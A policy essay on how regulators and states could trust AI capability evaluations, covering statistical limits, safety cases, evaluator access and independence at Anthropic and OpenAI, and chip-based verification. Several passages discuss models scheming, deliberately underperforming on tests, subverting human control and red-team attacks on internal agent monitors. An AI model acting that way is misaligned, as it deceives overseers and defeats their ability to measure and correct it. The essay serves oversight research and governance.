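When a model succeeds only some of the time, whether a test result shows that a law applies depends on the law's threshold. Mythos Preview's first 3 successes in 10 attempts give an interval of about 7% to 65% for its success rate. If a law applied to models with a success rate above 5%, the regulator could act, because the whole interval is above that threshold. The same result would not show whether a law with a 50% threshold applied. In *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee (2026) recommend checking whether a proposed action would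 be justified across the whole range of values the evidence supports. Their recommendation is for AI systems that judge people, for example in hiring.

The law would also have to specify the formula for calculating the interval. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns that the usual error bars are unreliable for small samples, and recommends alternatives, including the Wilson interval. For 3 successes in 10, the Wilson interval runs from about 11% to 60%, while the 7% to 65% above comes from the "exact" method. If the legal threshold were 10%, the model would be in breach under the Wilson method, because the whole interval is above the threshold, but the exact method would leave the question open. Both methods are standard, so each side could defend the one it preferred.

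All these limits account only for luck. They describe how often the model would succeed in the tester's set-up, so they hold for other set-ups only if the tester has fully elicited the model's ability. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens but might reach 30% with 50 million. If a tester gives this model ten attempts with the smaller budget, there is a 60% chance that all ten fail, and the tester would then report an upper limit of 26%. An attacker who paid for the larger budget could succeed 30% of the time, which is above the limit even though the tester calculated it correctly.

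In tests that AISI ran alongside the security company Irregular, raising the budget from 10 million to 50 million tokens let models solve roughly another 8% of AISI's tasks. Success rates rose by roughly the same amount each time the budget doubled. AISI cautions that METR's results suggest this pattern may not hold for all software tasks.

The limits also hold only if the tasks are representative. If a model answers 60% of a standard set of security questions correctly, a tester can predict a similar score on other questions from that set. But as Barnett and Thiergart note, the tasks that matter in the real world don't come from a standard set. Repeating the test more times can't correct for a poor choice of tasks.

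### False alarms

A hypothetical agreement covers 50 declared models, one of which breaks the rules. The inspector's test catches 80% of violators and wrongly flags 5% of compliant models. On average, the test will flag 0.8 violators and 2.45 compliant models (5% of 49), so only about one in four flags will be correct. The test also has a 92% chance of flagging at least one compliant model.

Most of the flags are false because violators are rare. If ten of the 50 models broke the rules, the same test would produce, on average, eight true flags and two false ones. A flag is therefore stronger evidence when an inspector already has a reason to suspect a particular model, such as a tip from an employee.

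It may seem odd that a test can wrongly flag a model when a success proves that the ability is present. But many rules would set a permitted level of ability, and a model below that level can be lucky. Suppose the agreement bans models that succeed more than 20% of the time on some task. The 49 compliant models have a true success rate of 10%, the violator has a rate of 40%, and the inspector gives each model ten attempts. The inspector then has to decide how many successes should count as a flag:

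| Successes needed for a flag | Chance of catching the violator | Chance of flagging each compliant model | Share of flags that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or more | 99% | 65% | 3% |
| 3 or more | 83% | 7% | 19% |
| 5 or more | 37% | 0.2% | 82% |

How readily a test should flag a model depends on which mistake the user of the test fears most. A regulator that refuses to license a safe model deprives the public of a useful product and may end up in court, but it can correct the mistake by testing again. If it licenses a dangerous model, the harm may happen before anyone notices, and nobody can recall a model whose weights are public. For the most serious harms, a regulator could reasonably flag a model after a single success and accept that most flags will be false, if a flag leads only to a few more weeks of testing.

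In practice, though, regulators may lean toward licensing, because the developer of a refused model will complain immediately, while nobody yet knows whom a wrongly licensed one will harm. The Singapore Consensus describes a related "evidence dilemma": early precautions may prove unnecessary or ineffective, but waiting for clear evidence can mean neglecting a risk altogether.

A state has more reason to fear making a false accusation. The accused state might leave the agreement, and other governments would be slower to believe the next accusation. The accuser may also have to reveal how it tests models. It would probably want at least five successes before accusing anyone publicly. It would then miss the violator almost two times in three, and a government considering cheating could calculate those odds too.

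More attempts would make this choice easier. If the inspector ran 100 attempts per model and flagged any model with at least 21 successes, the inspector would almost always catch the violator and would flag each compliant model less than one time in a thousand. Models with a true rate close to 20% would still be hard to classify, and more attempts would not fix a faulty grader or a weak harness.

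### The assumptions behind a clean result

In their other paper, *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart list the assumptions a developer makes when it treats a model's failure on a dangerous-capability test as a sign of safety. Three of these assumptions apply to models that already exist.

The developer assumes that its testers have considered every way the model could cause harm. It may be able to justify this assumption for misuse by people if its experts know at least as much about possible attacks as the attackers do, though that is difficult when the attacker is a state. The assumption is much harder to justify for a model acting on its own, because the model may find a method that no human has thought of.

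It also assumes that a model that fails the proxy tasks must also fail at the dangerous activity they stand in for. But a model that can't write a convincing phishing email, for example, might still break into a company through an unpatched server. Barnett and Thiergart think that testers with enough expertise might be able to justify the assumption for misuse, but they don't see how anyone could justify it for autonomous models.

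Finally, the developer assumes that its elicitation was good enough. To assess the risk of misuse, the testers only have to get more out of the model than an attacker could. If the public has only monitored access, testers can gain an advantage by fine-tuning a version without safety training. They lose most of that advantage if someone steals the weights or the developer publishes them. To assess the risk of a model acting on its own, the testers have to get close to the true limit of its abilities, even if it deliberately underperforms. Barnett and Thiergart know of no way to show that testers have done this.

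A regulator who licenses a training run has to predict what a model will be able to do before it exists. The usual method is to test current models for precursor abilities, which requires seven more assumptions:

| Assumption about future models | Barnett and Thiergart's assessment |
|---|---|
| Testers have considered all the threats the next models could pose | Not justifiable today; perhaps possible later for misuse, but not for autonomous models |
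| The proxy tasks measure the precursor abilities | Similar difficulties to proxy tasks for existing models |
| The dangerous ability can't emerge without the precursors | Nobody can show this rigorously at present |
| Testers fully elicit the precursor abilities | Similar difficulties to elicitation for existing models |
| Training takes enough extra computation to get from precursor to danger for testers to notice in time | Nobody can show this; both abilities may emerge together |
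| Evaluators track everything that improves models, including data and algorithms | May be feasible, especially if developers must report honestly |
| Forecasts based on the tests are accurate | No track record exists, and there may be too few generations of models to build one |

Barnett and Thiergart want developers to publish their assumptions and justifications unless doing so would alert attackers to new threats. They also want outside experts to review them. For high-risk systems, they would let development continue only if the assumptions hold "with very high probability".

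Barnett and Thiergart believe that nobody can currently justify several of the assumptions, so this rule would stop any high-risk project that relied on them. Even without the rule, the list gives a regulator specific questions to ask a developer. At least one developer would struggle to answer them. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one company's framework 10% for stating the assumptions behind its assurance processes and 0% for evidence that those processes were sufficient.

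### Who has to prove what

A fallible test can still justify a closer look. In the example with 50 models, suppose the inspector gives every flagged model a second test with the same error rates but independent errors. About 84% of the models flagged by both tests would be real violators, up from 25% after one test. However, the two tests together would catch only 64% of violators, down from 80% with one test. If both tests use the same faulty grader, their errors won't be independent, and the second will repeat many of the first one's false alarms.

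Conrad Stosz, head of governance at the research non-profit Transluce, told NPR that evaluation results are some of the best evidence the industry has about the safety of its models. A regulator that ignored these results would have to rely on worse evidence.

A test result can also shift the burden of proof to the developer. Barnett and Thiergart propose "conservative red lines", under which a developer halts development once a model shows a specified dangerous ability, and resumes only if it can make a stronger, more principled case for safety. Because tests tend to understate ability, these lines should be much stricter than they would be if tests were reliable. Barnett and Thiergart expect developers to resist, tempted to make a quick and incomplete fix or to argue that the science of evaluation is too immature to justify a halt.

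The burden of proof matters most when the result is inconclusive, as it often will be for a model near a threshold. An inconclusive result blocks the model if the developer has to prove that it is safe, but lets it through if the government has to prove that it is dangerous. Legislators may therefore affect more decisions by assigning the burden of proof than by choosing a better test.

Developers who bear the burden of proof can't meet it with tests alone, because tests can't prove that an ability is absent. Aviation and nuclear power use a *safety case*, which *Safety Cases for Frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) defines as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough in a particular setting. Test results are only part of that evidence. OpenAI has come to support something similar. It wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September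 2026) that structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. It described full safety cases as an aspiration and acknowledged that it would be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

Google DeepMind has published one for its Gemini 2.5 Pro model, and outsiders have examined it in detail. The company argues that the model can't cause severe harm by scheming, which means secretly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. It says a model would need both a basic awareness of its own situation and the stealth of a top human expert to cause such harm, and it uses evaluations to argue that Gemini lacks the necessary abilities.

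Stephen Barrett, Robin Bloomfield and colleagues reviewed this argument in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026). They praised Google DeepMind for being unusually open about its reasoning, but found that the tests supported a much narrower claim than the company had made. They judged the results to be moderate evidence that the model did not robustly show expert-level stealth on Google DeepMind's own tasks, and only weak evidence that it lacked such stealth in real use. Google DeepMind had not ruled out that the model was underperforming on purpose, or specified which tools and memory the model would have when employees used it.

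The reviewers also questioned whether severe harm requires stealth. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital deployed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million. Neither accident involved concealment. If a model with similar access could do similar damage by mistake, even a perfect test of stealth would not show that the model was safe.

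The reviewers concluded that behavioural tests alone cannot provide enough assurance for a high-stakes deployment decision. This standard may be stricter than the one Google DeepMind had in mind, because the reviewers could not tell whether the company had used the document to decide on deployment or written it only as research. A regulator deciding on a licence would need the stricter standard.

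A developer can make a stronger case by relying less on what the model can't do and more on the protections around it. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) builds on Google DeepMind's argument by adding control mechanisms and other safeguards. These could still prevent harm if the model turned out to be more capable than the tests suggested, so many objections that would defeat an argument based on inability alone become less serious.

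The regulator would then have to check the safeguards as well as the model. It would need to know where the model runs, which systems it can access and who monitors it. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues spent about four person-months on one round of review, and had to work out much of this information themselves because Google DeepMind had not published it.

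## What access and independence does an outside evaluator need?

The team that reviewed Google DeepMind's safety case had to reconstruct facts that the company's own safety staff could have looked up. How much an outside evaluator can establish depends partly on its *access*, meaning the models, records and people the developer lets it examine. It also depends on the evaluator's *independence*, meaning its freedom to choose its questions and publish the answers without losing money or future access.

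### Levels of access

Access usually deepens in roughly the following order, although a developer can grant one level and withhold an earlier one.

| Level of access | What an evaluator can't do without it |
|---|---|
| Queries to the public model | Run any test at all, since Inspect, Petri and the cyber ranges all work by querying a model |
| A version without refusals | Measure the model's full ability in dangerous fields |
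| Visible reasoning | Tell a refusal or a deliberate failure from a real lack of ability |
| Fine-tuning | Look for abilities that prompts alone don't bring out |
| Weights and internals | Use interpretability tools, or attacks that work on the model's internal state |
| Training records | Check whether training rewarded bad behaviour, or whether the model had already seen the test questions |
| Staff interviews | Learn how the company really uses and monitors the model, and which questions to ask |

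When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it had the first three levels of access. OpenAI provided the final model, a "railfree" version without safeguards, and the model's raw reasoning. It also provided a guide to setting up its Codex harness and answered a questionnaire about risk. Most of the tools described so far need no more access than this. A cyber range, for example, only needs a model that will follow instructions and issue commands.

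At the last two levels, an evaluator can answer questions about the company as well as the model. For its 2025 review of Anthropic's report on sabotage risk, METR read an unredacted copy and an internal critique by Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing Team, and interviewed key employees. For a later review, described in METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic answered more than two dozen questions and showed METR five passages that it had cut from the public version.

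Outside evaluators can find some faults only if they have access to a developer's internal systems. In 2026, a METR employee spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's systems for monitoring its own AI agents, and later a METR employee and a Redwood Research employee spent three weeks doing the same at OpenAI. METR lists new vulnerabilities from both exercises. The evaluators would not have found them by querying the public model, because the monitoring systems track what agents do within the company.

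### Why queries are not enough

The best-known argument for deeper access is *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), by Casper, Ezell and colleagues. With *black-box* access, a tester can send queries and read the answers but can't look inside the model. Casper and colleagues argued that a model accepts far too many possible inputs to sample properly, so a tester can easily miss a behaviour that only a rare input sets off. A black-box tester also can't study parts of a system separately, such as the model without its filters, and the model's explanations of its own answers may be wrong.

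*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, a 2024 paper, called for white-box access, which lets the tester examine and alter the model's internals, and "outside-the-box" access to materials such as code, documentation, training data and the developer's own test results. Evaluators had little of either at the time. *AI companies aren't really using external evaluators*, a 2024 post from the blog AI Lab Watch, noted that METR had tested GPT-4 and Claude 2 before release in the first half of 2023 but seemed to have had no special access since.

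Casper also co-wrote a more recent and more detailed study, *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026). It distinguishes access to the model from information about it and from the time allowed for testing. It also adds a middle category, *grey-box* access, which includes fine-tuning the model on the tester's own data and seeing the probabilities behind its output.

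Before a model writes each token, it gives every possible token a probability. A tester who can see these probabilities can calculate how likely the model is to write a particular dangerous answer, even when sampling would probably miss it. If the chance is 1 in 100,000, a tester who sampled 1,000 answers would have a 99% chance of never seeing it. The calculation works only for answers the tester has thought to check.

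White-box access adds gradients, which show how a small change to an input or an internal state would change the output. Testers can follow these step by step towards a failure instead of guessing. They can also use *probes*, simple classifiers that look for patterns in a model's internal activity, such as those associated with lying. Charnock and colleagues cite experiments in which attacks on a model's internals revealed dangerous abilities that ordinary prompting had not revealed.

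They combine these elements into three levels:

- AL1 is black-box access with minimal information. They suggest it for minor updates and low-risk models.
- AL2 is grey-box access with substantial information, such as test methods, sample sizes and the performance of safety filters. It might suit a model that is much more capable than the last one.
- AL3 is white-box access with comprehensive information, including full internal test reports. It might suit cases where the decision to deploy depends on the result.

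A licence would fall under AL3 by this standard. The EU's Code of Practice is vaguer. It calls only for "appropriate" access, which may mean best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative. Charnock and colleagues believe their three levels correspond to these three phrases, but that is their own reading, and a developer could argue for a less demanding one. *Frontier AI Auditing*, the founding framework of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, uses four "AI Assurance Levels", according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). If a law required only "deep access", the parties would be left to argue about which scale to use.

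Deeper access helps most when a model fails a test, because the tester then needs to know whether the model lacked the ability, refused the task or hid what it could do. Each further level of access helps to rule out one of these explanations. Even full white-box access can't show for certain which one is correct, since interpretability tools are fallible.

Evaluators also need enough time. The Code treats 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, but AISI and Apollo Research had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. Charnock and colleagues say that testers with three weeks or less can usually find only obvious problems, because they can't write new tests or rerun failed ones. But during a longer evaluation, the developer may change the model before release, leaving the evaluator with results for a version that is never released.

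Developers have good reasons to limit access. A tester can use a model's output probabilities to infer details of its size and design, and an evaluator that visits several companies could reveal one company's methods to another. Evaluators can also be hacked. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its keys for public models and later probed its systems, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality, the strictest of which keeps information from most of METR's own staff. Companies can also protect themselves by keeping the weights on their own servers, bringing evaluators on site or using technical protections.

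Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that even excellent access to a finished model comes too late. The behaviour behind the Hugging Face break-in arose much earlier in development, so testing the final version could not have caught it. Apollo adds that many risks depend on a company's procedures, for example whether its monitors cover every use of a model. It therefore wants evaluators to work inside the company with the same access as employees.

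### Anthropic's three tiers

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed much the same thing and committed his company to it. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised on 12 September that outside evaluators at OpenAI would have "employee-like access". At the end of the month, both companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, along with Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI. The signatories pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). The accord is voluntary, and a company could keep this pledge while giving its auditor far less access than an employee has.

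Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR on 15 October. Six METR employees received company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic's staff may talk to them as they would to a colleague working on alignment risk, according to Infobae. The METR employees may not see customer data, legally privileged material or details of model architecture.

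The first two exclusions are easy to defend, although some evidence of misuse will be in customer data. The third could matter more for safety, because a model's design affects how much of its reasoning it does in readable text. An evaluator who relies on that text would want to know about the design.

METR may publish its findings on Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices, and Anthropic can't veto them. Anthropic can require METR to remove information in narrow categories that both sides defined in advance. METR can then describe the cuts publicly and say whether it thinks they were justified, without revealing what was removed. The six evaluators work under enforceable agreements that separate them from the rest of METR, including colleagues who work with Anthropic on other projects.

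Most of Anthropic's evaluators get less than this. The company is developing three tiers:

| Tier | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| First | Narrow investigations | Needs Anthropic's approval |
| Second | More information | No approval needed, but Anthropic can require redactions, which the evaluator can challenge publicly |
| Third | Similar to an employee's | Similar to the second tier |

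METR is the only evaluator in the third tier. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is in the first tier and is reviewing the chapter of Anthropic's August risk report on chemical and biological weapons, one of the most dangerous subjects. Anthropic can currently stop SecureBio from publishing, but says it will consider giving it more access and more freedom to publish after this review.

These terms came out of hard bargaining. Reuters had reported a few days earlier that both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what reviewers could publish, because they feared leaks of trade secrets. In a report carried by CNA, an unnamed source told Reuters that Anthropic had since become more open. Another source said the issue is so difficult because the same information can be both valuable intellectual property and necessary evidence about a model's risks. The day before Anthropic's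 announcement, METR had published its own proposals, which included private interviews with staff, timely publication and openness about any limits on access.

### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI announced agreements with four outside organisations on 16 November, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each one has a separate task and separate terms:

| Assessor | Task | Terms |
|---|---|---|
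| Apollo Research | Find out whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would detect it | Six people for four months; two public reports |
| METR | Look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | METR sets priorities within that run; a second study, of OpenAI's monitoring, still needs an agreed scope |
| Transluce | Judge the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks, with about eight more planned for early 2027; no publication of results on internal-only models |
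| Goodfire | Study models' internals to monitor and debug training | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though Goodfire will publish some findings |

According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo will examine four questions about OpenAI's models: whether training rewards them for subverting human control, whether tests can provoke them to try it, whether they have tried it in use inside OpenAI, and whether their reasoning would reveal an attempt. Only the second question could be studied reasonably well from outside the company. For the first stage, OpenAI is providing training data, saved versions of models from different points in training, and records of behaviour that its monitors flagged.

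OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but it can't ask for a cut merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the cuts affect its conclusions. Under the terms quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, thezvi, Apollo can't publish information from a conversation with an OpenAI employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it another way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how that limits its conclusions.

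A reasonable argument for such a rule is that an employee may be mistaken or know only part of the story. The rule also gives OpenAI advance notice of what its employees have told the evaluators. Apollo can talk freely only to employees whom OpenAI has approved. If anyone else approaches it, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before the conversation becomes substantive, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). An employee who wanted to report something discreetly would have to find another way.

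### Does OpenAI's programme keep Altman's promise?

In an NPR report republished by Boise State Public Radio, Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said that OpenAI's outside assessors have narrow tasks. She said that only two of them seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. She thinks interviews matter because employees can point out what an evaluator has missed.

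Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired now say that the company is retreating from its promise. All three had worked closely with the outside investigators of the Hugging Face incident, and one of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the investigators' technical contact. He wrote that this kind of auditing works only if auditors get the access of an employee "as opposed to being hired to do a specific job". The researchers have a personal grievance, but they know better than most how much access the earlier investigators had. According to thezvi, OpenAI said the firings involved improper sharing of information with outsiders in a safety collaboration. Whether or not the firings were fair, other employees may now be more careful about what they tell an evaluator.

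Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI can in many cases approve both the members of the research teams and the staff they meet. The magazine discloses that its parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright. OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that METR's study is narrower than METR had proposed.

The company replies that this kind of work has no standards yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It says assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list. In its announcement, it linked the programme to the White House accord, under which it had agreed to "independent assessments of our safety controls" (quoted in ITPro, *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*).

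The programme probably satisfies the accord but falls short of what Altman promised, since employees don't normally need permission to talk to a colleague. Still, access to the records of OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run goes well beyond what evaluators usually got a year earlier. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) described outside assessments mainly as a way to confirm, or add evidence to, the company's safety claims. METR may discover something important in the largest run even though it can't examine others.

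None of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety procedures, which is a more serious gap for a regulator. Thezvi points out this gap and considers such a check the main purpose of an embedded evaluator. California's SB 53 penalises companies for breaking their published frameworks, but a regulator enforcing it would learn little from the four reports about whether OpenAI had broken its own.

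Working by invitation can also leave evaluators short of time, as it did in the earlier investigation of the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI first invited two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood for two days, and further invitations extended this to six days. They had so much material to review that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they considered less reliable than human researchers. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three investigators, wrote that the agents' work often missed key details or was wrong and overconfident.

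### Payment and conflicts of interest

Anthropic's standard for independence is that evaluators shouldn't hold shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. Its arrangement with Accenture, a large consulting firm, shows how hard that standard is to apply. Accenture's AI business, Faculty, will evaluate models, attack them to find faults and assess whether they behave as intended. Anthropic is paying for this work directly and has run a joint business group with Accenture since December 2025, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*.

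A group of evaluators objected to this kind of relationship in an open letter, arguing that embedded evaluators should have no other significant commercial business with the companies they assess. Accenture is big enough to survive without Anthropic's fees, but as a partner in a joint business it has a reason not to embarrass Anthropic, and it would lose more than the evaluation contract if the relationship broke down. Anthropic admits that nobody has settled the standards for funding evaluators, and it has discussed pilots with non-profits that would use their own money.

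OpenAI's protocols include sections on disclosing conflicts and on "cool off periods". The Information reported that OpenAI considered buying one of its assessors, Goodfire, for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined, as thezvi recounts. The refusal suggests that Goodfire values its independence. But its work on this project is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, so it will work more like a specialist contractor than an auditor.

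METR avoids the payment problem by taking no compensation for its evaluations, although its *Featured Research* notes that developers have given it access to models and free tokens. In August 2026, METR announced that it had raised about $71 million in commitments over six months.

Even so, METR depends on developers for access, and this has affected what it publishes. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which is unusually frank about this, says that METR offered the participating companies a "silent exit option", contested relatively few redactions and tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. METR also sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment. METR stands by its conclusions, and an editor might have cut the weak claims anyway. But readers can't tell whether a less dependent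 evaluator would have decided the close cases differently.

Developers also get to see drafts. OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary on Claude Opus 5.5, though METR approved the final text. METR disclosed both conditions, which helps readers judge how much weight to give the findings, but they still can't see anything the companies removed.

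### The Gujarat experiment

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year randomised trial in the Indian state of Gujarat that provides better evidence on who should choose and pay an auditor. Certain factories there had to have an environmental audit every year, and each chose and paid its own auditor. The researchers randomly selected 233 of the trial's 473 factories for a new system and left the others under the old one.

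The new system combined several changes. The researchers assigned auditors to factories at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool. Another team repeated the auditors' measurements at a random sample of factories. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulate matter, a form of air pollution. Repeat measurements showed that 59% did. A suspicious number of the auditors' readings were just under the limit. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading was within the limit. The factories also cut pollution by about 0.21 standard deviations on average, with the largest cuts among the worst polluters. Some audit firms worked under both systems and reported more honestly under the new one, so better auditors alone don't explain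 the improvement.

The trial is strong evidence that an auditor who depends on the company can become useless, even when the law requires the audit. It can't show which change mattered most, because every factory in the new system got random assignment of auditors, central payment and repeat measurements together. A government that copied only the central payment might get a much smaller improvement.

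The results carry over only partly to AI. A factory's emissions have a legal limit, and a second team with the same instrument should get a similar reading. An AI evaluation depends far more on the harness, the budget and the tester's skill, so an honest evaluator and a lazy one may both report that a model failed a task. This makes a bad evaluator harder to catch. It probably also makes dependence on the developer more dangerous, because an evaluator who wants to please the developer can try less hard without falsifying anything.

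Evaluators such as METR also differ from the auditors in Gujarat because they publish under their own names and would lose donors and staff if people stopped believing them. I would be surprised if METR invented a score. The more plausible problem, which METR itself described, is that an evaluator concedes a small point to keep its access.

Random assignment would be awkward too, because Gujarat had hundreds of factories, while there are only about five leading AI developers and few evaluators with the expertise to assess them. A public body could still choose the evaluator from a short list and pay it from a levy on developers. Repeat measurements are the easiest part to copy. A second team could rerun a random sample of the first team's tests with a larger budget or a different harness, and a regulator could give less work to evaluators who keep missing abilities that the second team finds.

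Neither the FRONTIER Act nor Anthropic's draft bill would go this far, since both would let developers pay their own verifiers or evaluators.

### When access is a legal right

News From The States' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) reports that California and dozens of countries want compulsory AI audits. A legal right of access, like the one the European Commission already has, would change an evaluator's position.

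The evaluator would no longer need the developer to invite it back, so it could contest every redaction and report every unflattering fact. It could also assume less good faith. An inspector needs practices that work even when a developer is trying to game the review, and METR said the practices in its 2025 review of Anthropic's sabotage report would not be robust to that.

A regulator could also choose the questions and ask every developer the same ones. At present, METR can see almost everything that Anthropic's own risk assessment staff can see, but at OpenAI it can study only one training run. If METR found more problems at Anthropic, the reason might just be that it had more access there. METR would have no findings about a developer that gave it no access, so that developer might seem safer than both.

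But a legal right can also make a developer's staff less helpful. Anthropic's employees may speak freely to METR because the worst likely outcome is a critical report. If the outcome could be a fine or a ban, the company's lawyers will want to attend the interviews, and engineers will answer only what the inspector asks. Inspectors depend on the developer's help. Without something like the harness guide OpenAI gave METR, an inspector with full legal access to a model might set it up badly and underestimate its capabilities.

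A law would have to explicitly cover what developers now leave out of voluntary agreements, including internal messages and private interviews with employees the inspector chooses. It would also have to protect employees who talk to inspectors. A right to inspect documents is of limited use if the inspector doesn't know which documents exist and the employees who do know are afraid of losing their jobs.

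Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to bank supervision, in which regulators place resident examiners inside the largest banks. The comparison fits METR's daily access but not its power. A bank examiner works for an authority that can punish the bank, while METR can only publish what it finds. That is one reason the negotiations over publication have been so difficult. A regulator could read the same confidential evidence and restrict the model without publishing the company's secrets.

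## How could two sides that distrust each other accept one test?

A regulator can force a developer to open its systems because both are subject to the same courts. If the United States and China agreed to limit their AI models, neither could force the other to comply, and each would suspect the other of rigging the tests. The country being inspected would also fear that inspectors would steal its model's weights, and the inspectors would fear that their hosts would steal the test questions.

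*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) gives three conditions for an evaluation between rival states. The inspector must be sure it is testing the right model, both sides must be able to protect their secrets, and the test must measure what it is supposed to measure, which is no easier between states than for a domestic regulator. Scher and Thiergart think the problems of identifying the model and protecting secrets are nearly solved in theory, at least for simple tests. They are less confident about practice because they assume the cheater is a state with a lot of money and skill.

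### A test inside a protected chip

Their main proposal is to run the evaluation in a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a chip. The chip encrypts the memory this area uses, so even the computer's owner shouldn't be able to read the data or change the program.

The proposal also relies on *hashes*, which are short strings that a standard formula calculates from files of any size. Changing a single weight in a model produces a completely different hash, and nobody can work backwards from the hash to the weights. Two parties can therefore check whether they have the same model by comparing hashes.

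*Double Blind Evals* (2026) describes such a test using PySyft, open-source software from the non-profit OpenMined. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, set out the cryptography for a similar one. Combined, the procedure is roughly this:

1. The host prepares its weights and the code that runs the model. The inspector prepares its test items and evaluation code. They can exchange mock versions first, to make sure the two sets of code work together.
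2. One side starts a protected area with software that both have agreed on. The chip hashes this software, creates a new encryption key and signs a statement covering both.
3. Each side checks the signature and compares the hash with that of the agreed software. If they match, it encrypts its own material so that only this protected area can open it.
4. Each side reviews the other's code, parts of which may be blacked out, and approves it.
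5. The chip runs the test. It then signs a statement that links the hashes of the model, the evaluation code and the test items to the result.
6. The inspector compares the model's hash with the hash from training or deployment.

The final comparison proves little unless the host also runs its deployed model in protected hardware. Otherwise, the host could submit a weak model for testing and claim that its deployed model had the same hash.

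The hashes must also cover more than the weights, because the same weights can do more with better tools or different instructions. Some commercial services already do part of this. According to *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026), Microsoft's confidential AI service publishes a policy that outsiders can verify. The policy specifies the approved versions of the model, the software that runs it and its standing instructions.

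### Who made the chip?

This procedure depends on a secret key inside the chip, and someone who extracted the key could sign a false result. Scher and Thiergart note that Nvidia did not design its version of the technology to withstand advanced physical attacks. An inspector would worry about such attacks because a host state might have the chip in its own building for months.

Researchers have also found several other kinds of attack on protected areas. Some infer secrets from side effects of a computation, such as its timing, while others interfere with the program or exploit the way the chip addresses its memory. The signed statement identifies the loaded software, so an inspector can reject versions with known faults, but this doesn't protect against a fault that only the host's intelligence service knows about.

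The two sides also have to trust the chip's manufacturer. Schnabl and colleagues used Amazon's technology and name Intel, AMD and Nvidia as alternatives, and all four companies are American. A Chinese inspector would have to believe that no US agency had a copy of the signing key, and a Chinese host would have to believe that the chip had no hidden way to leak the model's weights.

Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the test separately on chips from several manufacturers, so that each party can choose which result to trust. But this makes the secrets less safe, because a single compromised chip can leak them. Suppose there are two types of chip, each with an independent 10% chance of being secretly compromised. A cheat would have only a 1% chance of being able to forge both results, but a spy would have a 19% chance of being able to steal the weights from at least one chip. A state that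 cares more about its weights than about the agreement would prefer a single chip.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) calls for engineers to develop open designs for the security parts of AI chips, so that experts from many countries could examine the designs. Inspectors would also need a way to check that a finished chip matches its published design. The paper lists both as unsolved research problems.

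### Following a model as it changes

Developers often change a model between an outside test and its release. Comparing hashes would show that the model had changed, but not whether the developer had fixed a bug or trained it to attack power stations.

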